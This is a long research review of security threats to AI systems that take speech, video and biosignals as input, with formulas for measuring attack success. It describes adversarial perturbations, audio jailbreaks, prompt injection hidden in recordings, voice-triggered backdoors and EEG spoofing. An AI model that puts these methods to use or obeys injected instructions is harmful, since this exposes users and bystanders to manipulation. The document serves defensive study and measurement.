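# Security research priorities for speech, video and biosignal inputs to AI systems

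## How speech, video and biosignals enter AI systems and who can tamper with them

AI systems that began with typed text now also take in live speech, video and measurements of the human body. Security research on these inputs studies how attackers could use them to make a system misbehave or to learn things about people that they never chose to disclose, and how to prevent both. Developers built most current defences for text. They train models to refuse harmful written requests, and they filter the models' input and output text. These defences may not work on sound waves or brain recordings, which contain no written words until a machine converts them to text.

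A modality is a type of input that a model accepts, and an omni-modal model accepts text, images, audio and video together. A biosignal is an electrical or optical measurement of the body. EEG measures brain activity from the scalp, EMG measures muscle activity, ECG measures heart activity, and PPG uses light to track the pulse. Speech input is already widely used, with more than 150 million people a week talking to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

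### Two routes for one spoken request

Suppose a user gives a voice assistant a recording of a meeting and says, "Summarise this and email the tasks to Ana." The request and the recording both arrive as waveforms, which are sequences of numbers that each give the air pressure at one instant. Speech is commonly sampled 16,000 times a second, so ten seconds of it produces 160,000 numbers.

In a cascade, separate models handle the request in turn. A speech recogniser converts both waveforms into a transcript. A text language model writes the summary from the transcript and, if its developer has given it access to email, sends the message. A speech synthesiser then reads the reply aloud. OpenAI built the first voice mode of ChatGPT this way. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a study of hidden behaviour planted in speech models, describes cascades as still widely used because they are modular and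 work with existing text models.

The price of a cascade is whatever a transcript leaves out: hesitation, sarcasm, the apparent age of the speaker. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, gives the loss a measure, the "acoustic surplus" of a task:

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript, Y is the correct answer, and I(A; Y) is how much information the audio carries about the answer. The audio's surplus over the transcript is close to zero for a factual question but can be large for recognising emotion.

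An end-to-end audio-language model has no separate transcription stage. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such a model into an encoder, which turns the raw signal into numbers a model can work on; a projector, which converts those numbers into the form the language model uses for words; and the language model itself. Designs differ in what the language model receives, and *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three schemes.

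In the discrete-token scheme, the system matches each short stretch of sound to the nearest entries in a fixed codebook and passes on the entry numbers as tokens, which the language model treats like additional words. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Mimi, a widely cited codec (a trained compressor for sound). Mimi cuts audio into 12.5 frames a second and describes each frame with eight tokens, so ten seconds of speech become 125 frames, or 1,000 tokens laid end to end. The first token of each frame carries roughly what the speaker said, and the other seven carry how it sounded.

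The continuous-feature scheme skips the rounding. The encoder's output passes through the projector as vectors of decimal numbers, which keeps more acoustic detail. A hybrid design supplies the language model with tokens and continuous features together. (Lu and colleagues use "hybrid" for something else, a model in which a stream of text leads and the audio output follows. Chen and colleagues' sense concerns the input, which is the part that an attacker with a loudspeaker can reach.)

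The two routes may differ less than the diagrams suggest. Billa paired several end-to-end models with cascades built on the same language model, so any difference had to come from the handling of sound. On sorting news items by topic, the Ultravox model agreed with its matching cascade at a kappa of 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Billa also found that words of the transcript emerged in the model's internal states and that the models needed this text-like content to do their tasks. Qwen2-Audio diverged more from its cascade, with kappas between 0.54 and 0.85 on tasks that need only a transcript. These models are small, and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence that an end-to-end model can work like a cascade than that current products do.

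### Where a text filter can work

A cascade has two good places for a text filter, one between the recogniser and the language model and one between the language model and the synthesiser. Every word that reaches the language model passes through the first filter. If an attacker tricks the recogniser into transcribing a command that no human listener can hear, the command still appears in the transcript, where the filter can catch it. The filter has no access to tone of voice or background sound, but neither does the language model.

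An end-to-end model produces no separate transcript for a text filter to check. If it forms something like a transcript internally, it does so in hidden states that an ordinary text filter cannot process. An operator can run a separate recogniser alongside the model and filter its output, but a sound built to mislead the audio-language model may not mislead the recogniser, and the transcript would then look harmless. The operator can still inspect the text of the reply and any commands the model sends to other software.

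Commercial designs can combine a voice model with a text model. OpenAI's GPT-Live, released in July 2026, takes in sound and produces speech at the same time (full-duplex), and hands harder work to a text model. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), it gives developers transcripts and the text of its responses. Text filters can therefore check the transcript, the response and the delegated task, but the text model receives only what the voice model passes to it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on inputs and outputs during the conversation, which can steer or interrupt a response or end the call. Filtering continuous speech raises timing problems that are mostly absent from written chat. A filter may have to judge half a sentence, and a user may hear the start of a reply before the filter stops it.

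### Video and body signals

A video camera commonly records between 24 and 60 frames a second, far more than a language model can process at reasonable cost, so the system samples them. At one frame a second, it keeps 60 of the 1,800 frames in a minute of footage shot at 30 frames a second. Whatever happens between the sampled frames never reaches the model, which is a security problem as well as a loss of detail. An image encoder cuts each sampled frame into small squares and turns every square into a vector. A compression step then merges vectors until the clip fits into the model's input. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes sparse attacks on video, which alter a few frames, from dense attacks, which alter all of them. A text filter can check the soundtrack's transcript, text that another program extracts from the picture,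 a caption and the model's answer, though a caption of a busy street omits far more than a transcript of a sentence does.

Biosignals take a longer physical path. In a wheelchair that moves when its user imagines moving a hand, electrodes on the scalp pick up very faint voltages, an amplifier strengthens them, and a converter turns them into numbers. Software then filters out unneeded frequencies, a decoder assigns the result to one of a few classes, and a controller turns the class into a movement. In a medical system, the last step is a diagnosis or an alarm instead. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give typical figures in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. One of their datasets has 22 channels. They reduce each channel to 128 readings a second and filter it to between 4 and 40 cycles a second. The decoder receives two seconds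 at a time, or 5,632 numbers, and chooses between left hand, right hand, feet and tongue.

Larger models trained on many people's recordings each have their own preparation steps. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) compares several of these models. It lists the EEG model BENDR as taking 19 channels at 256 readings a second in one-minute blocks, with missing electrodes filled in with zeros. Among the ECG models, ECG-FM uses five-second segments at 500 readings a second, and CREMA uses ten-second segments at 250. The same recording therefore becomes quite different numbers in different systems, and an alteration computed for one system may not survive the resampling in another. *Neural Codecs as Biosignal Tokenizers* (Avramidis, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a codec to turn EEG and EMG into tokens closely related to discrete speech tokens.

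An attacker can enter this path at several points. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, a survey of neurotechnology security, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) single out the amplifier and the converter, where the signal is often still raw and unencrypted. Meng and colleagues tamper with the filtering stage, and they describe earlier experiments in which attackers added a pulse during recording or altered the signal just before the decoder. A text filter is almost useless at these points because no text exists before the output. Even when the output is text, as with a keyboard controlled by brain signals, a filter built to find harmful content would miss most attacks, because a wrong letter or a wrong diagnosis is false but not offensive.

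### The adversarial perturbation

Many attacks on these inputs share one piece of mathematics. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. Let x be the original signal, f the model, y* the result that the attacker wants and d the change. The attacker looks for a d that satisfies

f(x + d) = y*, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε

where ‖d‖ is some measure of the size of the change and ε is the budget, the largest size the attacker allows. To make this a problem that a computer can solve by small improvements, researchers replace the first condition with a loss L, a number that falls as the model's output comes closer to y*:

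minimise L(f(x + d), y*) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both this targeted form and an untargeted one, in which the attacker accepts any error and so maximises the loss on the correct answer.

The budget is a proxy for whether anyone would notice the attacker's changes, and what people notice depends on the signal. For EEG, Meng and colleagues write the standard limit as |d(c, t)| ≤ ε for every channel c and every instant t, so that no single reading moves by more than ε. In audio, a slight room echo changes almost every reading in a waveform but still sounds natural, so Chen and colleagues set their limit on perceived similarity. They also require a single altered recording to produce the attacker's result across many possible requests, which matters for live systems because the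 attacker controls a piece of audio but does not know what the user will ask about it.

An attacker searching for an adversarial input has more room in continuous signals than in text, partly because the signals can be adjusted more finely. Ten seconds of audio has 160,000 readings, each of which can take 65,536 values in the usual 16-bit format, and changing one reading by a few steps is inaudible. A transcript of ten seconds of speech has perhaps 25 words, and the smallest possible edit replaces a character or a word, which a reader may well notice and which may change the meaning. NIST names these two constraints, a discrete domain and the need to preserve meaning, as the main obstacles to adversarial examples in text. With continuous inputs, an attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in which a tiny change to each number lowers the loss fastest. Text doesn't allow such tiny changes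 because there are no intermediate values between two words.

The number of values an attacker can adjust also matters. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its input readings, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. An attacker who can change each reading by at most ε can raise the score by up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) by increasing the readings with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. If the weights are similar in size, this maximum increase grows in proportion to n, so changes too faint to hear in any single reading can add up to a large change in the score over 160,000 readings. Real models are not weighted sums, but near a given input they often behave enough like one for the argument to apply.

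Discrete audio tokens offer partial protection at best. Rounding sounds to codebook entries interrupts the gradient and erases changes too small to push a sound from one entry to another. But Chen and colleagues found a way to estimate the gradient across the rounding step, and their attack also worked on a model that uses discrete tokens. According to Luo and colleagues, continuous features give attackers more room, while tokens may discard acoustic cues that a safety check would need. Physical conditions may be a more serious obstacle for attackers, because a perturbation played through a loudspeaker has to survive the room, the microphone and the compression that follows. Text inputs are also vulnerable. NIST cites a case in which a forbidden word drawn in typed characters got past a chatbot that refused the same word in plain spelling.

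### Who attacks, and whom it harms

Different people can use the same technique, perturbation, for different ends. Five kinds of attack recur in research on these inputs.

| Attack | Who mounts it | What the attacker can touch | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Everything the user says, plays or types | Mostly people outside the conversation, and the provider |
| Prompt injection | A third party | Material that the model processes for the user, but not the user's own instructions | The user |
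| Backdoor | Someone with access to the training data, the code or the model before release | The training and, in most forms, a later input that carries the trigger | Whoever relies on the finished model |
| Sensor spoofing | Someone near the sensor, or someone who holds recordings of the victim | The physical signal, or what the sensor reports | The wearer of the device, or the person whom the attacker impersonates |
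| Inference of private facts | Anyone who obtains the signal, the operator included | Nothing; a copy is enough | The person in the recording |

A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The user wants this outcome, so the audio can sound strange. Prompt injection works against the user. In the meeting example, a participant could hide an instruction in the recording, and the assistant might then email the summary to a stranger. This attack is technically harder because the user must not hear anything odd. NIST traces prompt injection to a basic feature of language models, which receive data and instructions through the same channel. Speech makes this worse because one stretch of audio may contain both the user's request and the material it is about.

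A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training and activates with a chosen trigger. The model performs as well as before on ordinary inputs, so standard tests miss the backdoor. Wen and colleagues list noises and background music as typical audio triggers. *You Are the Trigger* uses a speaker's voice as the trigger, so the attack requires no unusual sound.

Spoofing makes a sensor, or the software behind it, accept a false signal as real. The simplest form is replaying an old recording. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (Tapal and Bagley, 2026) studies a more refined attack, in which algorithms alter stolen EEG recordings until a system that identifies people by their EEG accepts them. The attack's success depends heavily on what the victim was doing during the recording. Spoofing can also happen at a distance. Bagley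 and colleagues describe an experiment in which the wires of EEG electrodes acted as aerials, allowing a radio transmitter about three metres away to insert signals that the equipment registered as brain activity.

Someone can infer private facts from these inputs even when the system works as its makers intended. A prosthetic hand reads its wearer's muscle signals to move, and Bagley and colleagues point out that the same signals can identify the wearer across days and sessions. People can't replace leaked muscle or brain patterns the way they can replace a password, and old recordings may reveal more as decoding methods improve. NIST's related term, attribute inference, is narrower and covers recovering sensitive facts about people in a model's training data.

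### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Some models also return confidence scores, which show the attacker whether a change to the input helped. If the model returns only its final answer, the attacker needs more queries to find an input that works, although NIST reports that recent methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

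An attacker without access to the target model can use a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a fully open substitute model and then using it on the closed target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between answers. Transfer attacks are a realistic concern for voice products because, as Chen and colleagues note, many providers publish the weights of their audio-language models or of closely related models.

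An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their control over the input. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' work knows every model parameter but cannot change the user's request. Someone with a radio transmitter near an EEG headset may be able to override the whole signal without knowing anything about the software. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing both what the attacker knew and how much of the input they controlled.

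An adaptive attacker also knows which defence is in place and adjusts to it. NIST includes this knowledge in its definition of a white-box attack, and earlier research shows why it matters. According to NIST, Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks around 13 published defences and got past all of them.

### Three meanings of a defence that "transfers"

Defence transfer means that a defence developed for one modality remains effective for another. It differs from a transfer attack, in which an attack developed against one model also works on another. Researchers and companies use "defence transfer" for three different claims, and readers can easily mistake a weak claim for a strong one.

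The strongest reading is that the same trained component works unchanged on the new kind of input. The simplest example is a text filter that reads the transcript in a cascade. OpenAI makes this type of claim when it applies its text models' monitoring, review and enforcement systems to GPT-Live, and when it relies on the safeguards of the text model to which GPT-Live delegates work. A researcher can test such a claim by running the unchanged component on the new kind of input and comparing the results with those on text.

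When people say that a defence carries over from one type of input to another, they often mean only that the same method works after retraining. For example, developers can use adversarial training, which adds perturbed inputs with the correct answers to the training data, on images, speech or EEG. But training an image model this way does nothing to protect a speech model. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier review that considered moving backdoor defences from images to audio in this sense. Success after retraining shows that the method is general, but not how much the new data and retraining cost or how much accuracy the model loses on clean inputs.

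Sometimes only the design principle carries over from one system to another. NIST advises developers to treat a model as an untrusted part of a larger system and to limit what its outputs can trigger. This is as sensible for a wheelchair as for an email assistant, but engineers must build the wheelchair's safeguards almost from scratch, and test results from the email assistant provide little evidence that those safeguards work.

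Bagley and colleagues suggest that how directly engineers can apply existing security methods to brain-sensing devices depends on the distance from the body. Engineers can adopt encryption and secure communication protocols more or less directly near the application and the cloud server. The closer a defence has to work to the brain and its signals, the more likely engineers are to need modified or new protocols. A text filter cannot distinguish brain activity from a radio signal on an electrode wire. Engineers can still apply one practice from text security there, which is to check where an input came from before the system acts on it.

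## What existing surveys and research agendas cover

Four recent literature surveys are relevant to speech, video and body signals. Wen and colleagues (June 2025) cover attacks on models that take in sound or video. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, March 2026) covers language models that accept more than one type of input. Luo and colleagues (May 2026) cover audio-language models, and Bagley and colleagues (July 2026) cover neurotechnology. These surveys summarize what researchers have studied, so they are weak evidence of what attackers do.

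### How the surveys chose their papers

Jain and colleagues describe their method in the most detail. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, for terms related to adversarial attacks, large language models and four modalities (text, vision, audio and video). They then ran extra searches for attacks on audio, which they knew to be less studied. They included only peer-reviewed works in English about models that combine a language model with at least two types of input. The input requirement excludes stand-alone speech recognisers and, in effect, the decoders in brain-controlled wheelchairs. They also left out privacy leaks, unless a work presented them as attacks on multimodal systems.

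Proportions are most informative in Jain and colleagues' survey. None of the other three surveys devotes a main section to how papers were found or selected, so their counts mainly reflect what the authors chose to include. Wen and colleagues include many older speech recognisers alongside recent language models. Luo and colleagues treat security as one part of trustworthiness, together with subjects such as fairness and hallucination (answers that the audio does not support), and they invite readers to send in papers they missed. Bagley and colleagues set out to list the places where an attacker could reach a brain-computer interface, from the chip supply chain to the user's own thinking, rather than to list papers.

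### What the counts measure

Jain and colleagues analyse 88 works, of which 65 concern attacks or vulnerabilities and 23 concern defences. Of the 65, 58 involve images or video, nine involve audio and only four involve video specifically. Two of the nine audio works, Zhang and colleagues' attack on voice assistants using inaudible commands and Carlini and Wagner's attack on speech-to-text software, are from 2017 and 2018. Both are now outdated, and the survey should have excluded them under its own rule against stand-alone speech systems. The 23 defence works deal with images, text, software agents or neural networks in general, and none is specific to speech or video. Eight of them are from 2018 or 2019.

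Jain and colleagues take these figures as a sign of uneven research coverage, not of relative danger. Their caution is justified. Researchers tend to study what is easy to obtain, and image models have long come with open code and standard datasets. Peer review also takes months. Of the 67 benchmarks (standard tests) that Luo and colleagues list for audio-language models, 28 are from 2026, so a rule against preprints removes much of the newest work. The low figure for audio is fairly solid as a measure of peer-reviewed research, since the extra searches could only have raised it. The figure for video is less certain because it had no extra searches. Neither figure measures how often people mount these attacks outside a laboratory. Replaying a recorded voice to fool a phone system could be common and still produce few papers, because it offers little new to publish.

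The ratio of 65 attack papers to 23 defence papers describes the literature, and products could be better or worse protected than it suggests. Attacks are quicker to publish because an attack paper has to demonstrate one failure, while a convincing defence has to hold up against many attacks. Companies may also keep their defences private.

### Mature attacks and reactive defences in audio

The summary tables in Wen and colleagues' survey list 25 works on adversarial attacks, ten on jailbreaks, others on backdoors, and 13 defences. All 13 defences protect speech recognisers, audio classifiers or systems that identify speakers, and none protects an audio-language model. Wen and colleagues stated in June 2025 that no defences against jailbreaks were available for audio-visual models.

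Eleven months later, Luo and colleagues found almost the reverse, with several defences against jailbreaks and very little against backdoors, bias or leaks of private information. Part of this change is progress, and the rest is due to scope. Luo and colleagues concentrate on audio-language models, so they leave out the backdoor defences for speech recognisers that Wen and colleagues included.

Luo and colleagues' main finding is that research on attacks has matured, while defences remain rudimentary and mostly respond to attacks already known. They count five areas of attack research: manipulated signals, jailbreaks, backdoors, privacy and bias. This list somewhat overstates the attackers' lead, since a model can be biased or reveal a speaker's age without anyone attacking it. But defences still lag when privacy and bias are excluded, because defenders have concentrated on jailbreaks and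 neglected the rest.

Luo and colleagues argue that time alone will not close the gap, which they attribute largely to the signal itself. A text filter can measure how improbable a passage is, but it is hard to draw a boundary around "safe" waveforms in a continuous signal without damaging ordinary speech. This argument is strongest for inaudible perturbations and much weaker for harmful requests in plain speech.

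Luo and colleagues also blame the way developers train audio-language models. Most of these models inherit their refusals from a language model that learned them from text alone, so they may refuse a written request and then comply with the same words spoken in a different manner. Luo and colleagues want developers to include sound in refusal training, so that it penalises manipulative acoustic patterns as well as harmful words.

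Luo and colleagues' third explanation is that attackers can easily adapt methods from image and text research, while defenders have no shared leaderboard that compares models across the whole range of threats. Without one, they argue, developers have more reason to compete on performance than on security. The survey's overview does mark 14 of the 67 benchmarks as covering safety, six as covering privacy and four as covering authentication (whether a voice or recording is genuine).

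### What the surveys' authors ask for next

Luo and colleagues propose several layers of defence. The first would clean the audio before it reaches the encoder, for example by adding noise and having a generative model reconstruct the speech, to try to remove the attacker's changes. Another would separate the speaker's identity from the words inside the model, so that the model could answer a question without keeping a voiceprint. They also want automated attackers to test models continually with varied accents, rooms and tactics. These tests would report how many turns of conversation it takes to break the model's behaviour, rather than a single score. Developers would also have to measure the side effects of protection, including how often a defended model refuses harmless requests.

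Some of these proposals conflict with one another. Removing the speaker's identity protects privacy but also discards the information a bank needs to recognise a customer by voice. Cleaning the audio may remove information that the task requires. Luo and colleagues themselves cite a benchmark, RSA-Bench, whose results suggest that standard noise removal can worsen a model's later reasoning.

Defences for live audio also have to be fast. Wen and colleagues point out that running a large model uses most of the available time and leaves only a short window for rejecting a malicious input. A cleaning step would have to fit into that window. They also call for defences that work against more than one type of attack, and suggest that purification methods developed against adversarial perturbations might help against jailbreaks. Their list of future work also has five entries on attacks, including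 attacks that need fewer queries to the target. They justify this work as a way to find weaknesses early, but it would also add to the imbalance that Luo and colleagues describe.

Jain and colleagues' requests are more general. They find that robustness tests are fragmented, particularly for combinations other than images and text, and that defences are often specific to one class of attack and may not work for other modalities.

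### The separate literature on body signals

Research on attacks on biosignals is about 15 years old and has its own name, neurosecurity, though someone who read only the surveys of AI models might not know it exists. It draws on neuroscience, medicine and hardware engineering as well as computer science. EEG has been a main focus. Bagley and colleagues consider the amount of research worryingly small given the number of threats and how fast the devices are improving.

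Their survey classifies attack surfaces and collects defences, many of them from other fields, that engineers could use immediately. A manufacturer can give each device a cryptographic identity, make it reject software without a valid signature, encrypt recordings with methods designed to withstand future quantum computers, and block every program that its security team has not approved. These measures protect the device and its data, but they do not help a decoder detect an adversarial perturbation in a correctly signed recording. Recommending a method from another field also does not show that it works on EEG.

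Bagley and colleagues also want companies to decide how long to keep neural recordings by estimating what future models could infer from them, not what current models can. They cite a study that decoded more than fifty classes of mental process from brain scans archived for unrelated purposes, and others that re-identified people from supposedly anonymous ECG recordings and chest X-rays. The same reasoning applies to archived voice recordings.

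As the fields converge, the surveys will miss some products. A headset that passed brain signals and speech to a language model would meet Jain and colleagues' requirement of two input types, but their search terms did not include biosignals.

### Official and scientific agendas

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a meeting on research priorities for AI security on 20 and 21 April 2026 at the request of the National Science Foundation. The agenda (National Academies, *Securing AI Systems*, 2026) listed seven sessions, on subjects such as threat modelling, AI agents, evaluation, and adapting established security methods. No session was devoted to speech, video or biosignals, though such inputs may have come up, since the speakers included a specialist in detecting manipulated media and another in the perception systems of automated vehicles. D'Amico (2026),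 writing about the meeting in *Securing AI Systems*, names scientific research, drug discovery and financial services as the high-impact applications under discussion.

The meeting was meant to lead to a paper on research priorities and gaps. In August 2026 the project page, the National Academies' *Toward a Research Agenda for Securing Artificial Intelligence*, still described that paper as in progress. The paper's assignment covers new vulnerabilities, defences and gaps in knowledge. It mentions no particular modality, so the paper may cover speech, video and biosignals but isn't required to. The National Academies have also published a separate consultation that is easy to mistake for this paper. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, it concerns how AI helps people attack and defend computer systems in general.

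NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in 2025, sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants, knows and controls. It can accommodate any modality and discusses some video attacks separately, but it has no category for biosignals. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is broader. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and attacks through a model's inputs are one of its many topics.

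NIST's newer plans concern incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes work on incident guidance, AI agents, and the records that investigators need. If a company keeps only transcripts of audio inputs, investigators cannot find a perturbation that existed only in the waveform, but keeping the waveforms creates the kind of biometric archive that worries Bagley and colleagues.

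Other groups also organise their priorities by institution or by type of system. The security company Irregular wrote a field-wide agenda with the research organisation RAND, drawing on more than 20 experts. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists policy, cooperation between government and industry, and technical engineering among its themes. The Computing Community Consortium, a group of US computing researchers, responded to a government request for information on securing AI agents, as Mackoul reports in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agenda for agents can appear complete even if it treats every input as text.

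The table below compares the lists by modality. An entry means only that a topic appears, and its treatment may be very shallow. In their comparison of earlier surveys, Luo and colleagues credit a 2023 overview by Latif and colleagues with covering all six of their topics, although they describe safety in their text as peripheral in such overviews.

| Modality | Attacks | Measurement | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
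| Speech and other sound | Broad coverage in Luo and colleagues and Wen and colleagues; nine works in Jain and colleagues | 67 benchmarks in Luo and colleagues, 14 of them on safety; no shared leaderboard | 13 defences for older types of system in the tables of Wen and colleagues; a few against jailbreaks in Luo and colleagues |
| Video | Four works in Jain and colleagues; a few attacks on video-language models in Wen and colleagues | Fragmented, according to Jain and colleagues | None specific to video in Jain and colleagues; Wen and colleagues describe a detector that checks whether sound and picture match |
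| Biosignals | Attack surfaces from chips to cognition in Bagley and colleagues | No well-validated way to detect cognitive anomalies, according to Bagley and colleagues | Mostly established security methods, recommended by Bagley and colleagues |
| No particular modality | NIST's taxonomy; threat modelling at the National Academies meeting | A session on evaluation at the National Academies meeting | Adapting established security methods at the same meeting; NIST's plans for incident response |

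## How the risk of a new input type is measured

The shared leaderboard that Luo and colleagues find missing would require researchers to agree on measurements. Two teams can report success rates of 30% and 60% for the same attack on the same model because one allowed a single try and the other fifty, or because they counted different answers as successes. Most definitions of these measurements come from research on text. Sound, video and body signals add further problems, such as how to measure whether anyone would notice the attack.

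### Attack success, benign refusal and delay

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's result. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it for jailbreaks as

attack success rate = (1/n) Σ E(xᵢ, oᵢ)

Here n is the number of harmful requests, xᵢ is a request after the attacker has altered it, oᵢ is the model's answer, and E is 1 if an evaluator finds the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a prompt injection, E would instead be 1 if the model followed the third party's instruction, and for an attack on a brain-controlled wheelchair, it would be 1 if the decoder chose the direction the attacker intended.

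To measure how often an attacker can make a voice agent misuse a tool, Chen and colleagues multiply three shares: how often the agent calls the tool, how many of those calls have valid syntax, and how many of the valid calls run with the intended arguments. In one test the shares were 0.63, 0.97 and 0.96, for a success rate of 0.59. The separate shares are more useful to a defender than the product because they show that nearly all the failures occurred when the agent didn't call the tool.

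The benign refusal rate has the same form:

benign refusal rate = (1/m) Σ R(xⱼ, oⱼ)

where m is the number of harmless requests and R is 1 if the system refuses. The counterpart for a biosignal is the share of genuine signals that a defence rejects, such as real commands that a wheelchair ignores.

A defence should be judged on both its attack success rate and its benign refusal rate, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Suppose a voice product receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A defence that lowers attack success from 20% to 5% prevents 150 harmful answers. If it also raises benign refusal by ten percentage points, it refuses another 99,900 harmless requests. Whether the defence is worthwhile depends on how harmful the 150 answers would have been. Benign refusal should also be compared with the rate before the defence was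 added. The ten undefended models in the audio study by Feng, Li Liang and colleagues already refused 17% of harmless requests on average, so only the increase above 17% is due to the defence.

Average delay over all requests can make a defence look fast merely because it refuses many of them. The same study timed a guard model that checks each recording before the audio-language model receives it. The check took 0.136 seconds, but on requests that every model refused, the average total time, including the evaluation of the answer, fell from 2.79 to 1.96 seconds because blocked requests never reach the slower audio-language model. For live speech, the most useful figure is probably the time before a user with a harmless request hears the first sound of the answer.

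### Repeated tries

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds independently with chance p, then N tries all fail with chance (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with chance

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When Feng, Li Liang and colleagues had a synthetic voice read harmful requests aloud, with no further trick, the models complied at an average rate of 0.071. The strongest attack in the study used 20 tries per request and succeeded at a rate of 0.458. With p = 0.071, the formula gives a success rate of 0.14 after two tries, 0.445 after eight, 0.485 after nine and 0.77 after 20, so an attacker would need about eight plain readings to match the strongest attack.

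The formula overshoots partly because each of the 20 tries used a different recording, varied by language, accent, emotion or other features of the voice. The models always chose the most probable next word, so replaying an identical recording would have produced the same response. The 0.071 is also an average over ten models, whose individual rates ran from 0 to 0.22.

Differences in difficulty between requests have a similar effect. If ten of 100 requests succeed half the time and the other 90 succeed 2.3% of the time, the average for a single try is still 0.071. After 20 tries, almost all of the easy requests have succeeded but only 38% of the hard ones, so the overall success rate is 0.44. Extra tries add nothing once a request has succeeded, so for a given average, variation in difficulty can only lower the curve.

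Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this on jailbreak data from 2024 in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. The success rate for each request followed the formula, but the average across requests rose far more slowly because a few requests had very small chances of success. The models are now old, but the argument is arithmetic, so it does not depend on them.

A different team, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the pattern into a forecast. They assume that the chances of success across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large N this gives

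attack success rate after N tries ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is small when many requests are very hard. At α = 0.4, halving the share of requests that still hold out takes between five and six times as many tries. From 100 tries per request, the team predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack with the lower success rate on the first try had overtaken its rival by the fifteenth.

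Others dispute the shape of the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) divides requests into those that succeed on nearly every try, those that rarely succeed, and those with exactly zero chance of success. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution across requests and finds no clean power law. The choice of curve matters most for forecasts far beyond the tested range, since it is hard to tell a chance of one in 10,000 from zero with only 100 tries. The curve may also be quite different for the strongest models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which used text, one attack that rewrites its request after each failure succeeded 477 times against Fable 5, including 247 times at the first step.

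Success rates from studies that count tries differently measure different things. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published comparison in which one text attack scored 0.89 with 392 tries per request and another scored 0.31 with one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In the researchers' own experiment, they sent plain harmful requests 50 times each to an old Llama 2 model, with its randomness set high, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on that model, though with a different evaluator. A fair test of an audio attack would give the plain recording as many tries as the altered one, with the same randomness in the model's answers.

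### Sampling error

A test with 100 requests leaves a lot of room for luck. If 7 succeed, the estimate is 7%, but the underlying rate could be half or twice that. The Wilson interval gives the range:

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 7 in 100 the result is 3.4% to 13.7%.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 2.0% to 12.0%. It fails at zero successes, where it gives an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows in simulations that such intervals miss the true value too often on small test sets, and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for yes-or-no outcomes. An attack that never succeeds in 100 requests could still have a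 true success rate of up to 3.6%, by the exact method that *Depth, Not Breadth* uses.

Many comparisons of defences are too small to support a ranking. If one defence lets through 7 of 100 requests and another lets through 14 of a different 100, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 15 percentage points, so the two may be equally good. Running both defences on the same requests usually helps, because both then face requests of the same difficulty. Otherwise the researcher needs more requests. If the first defence let through 28 of 400, for example, the 95% interval for its own rate would narrow to 4.9% to 9.9%.

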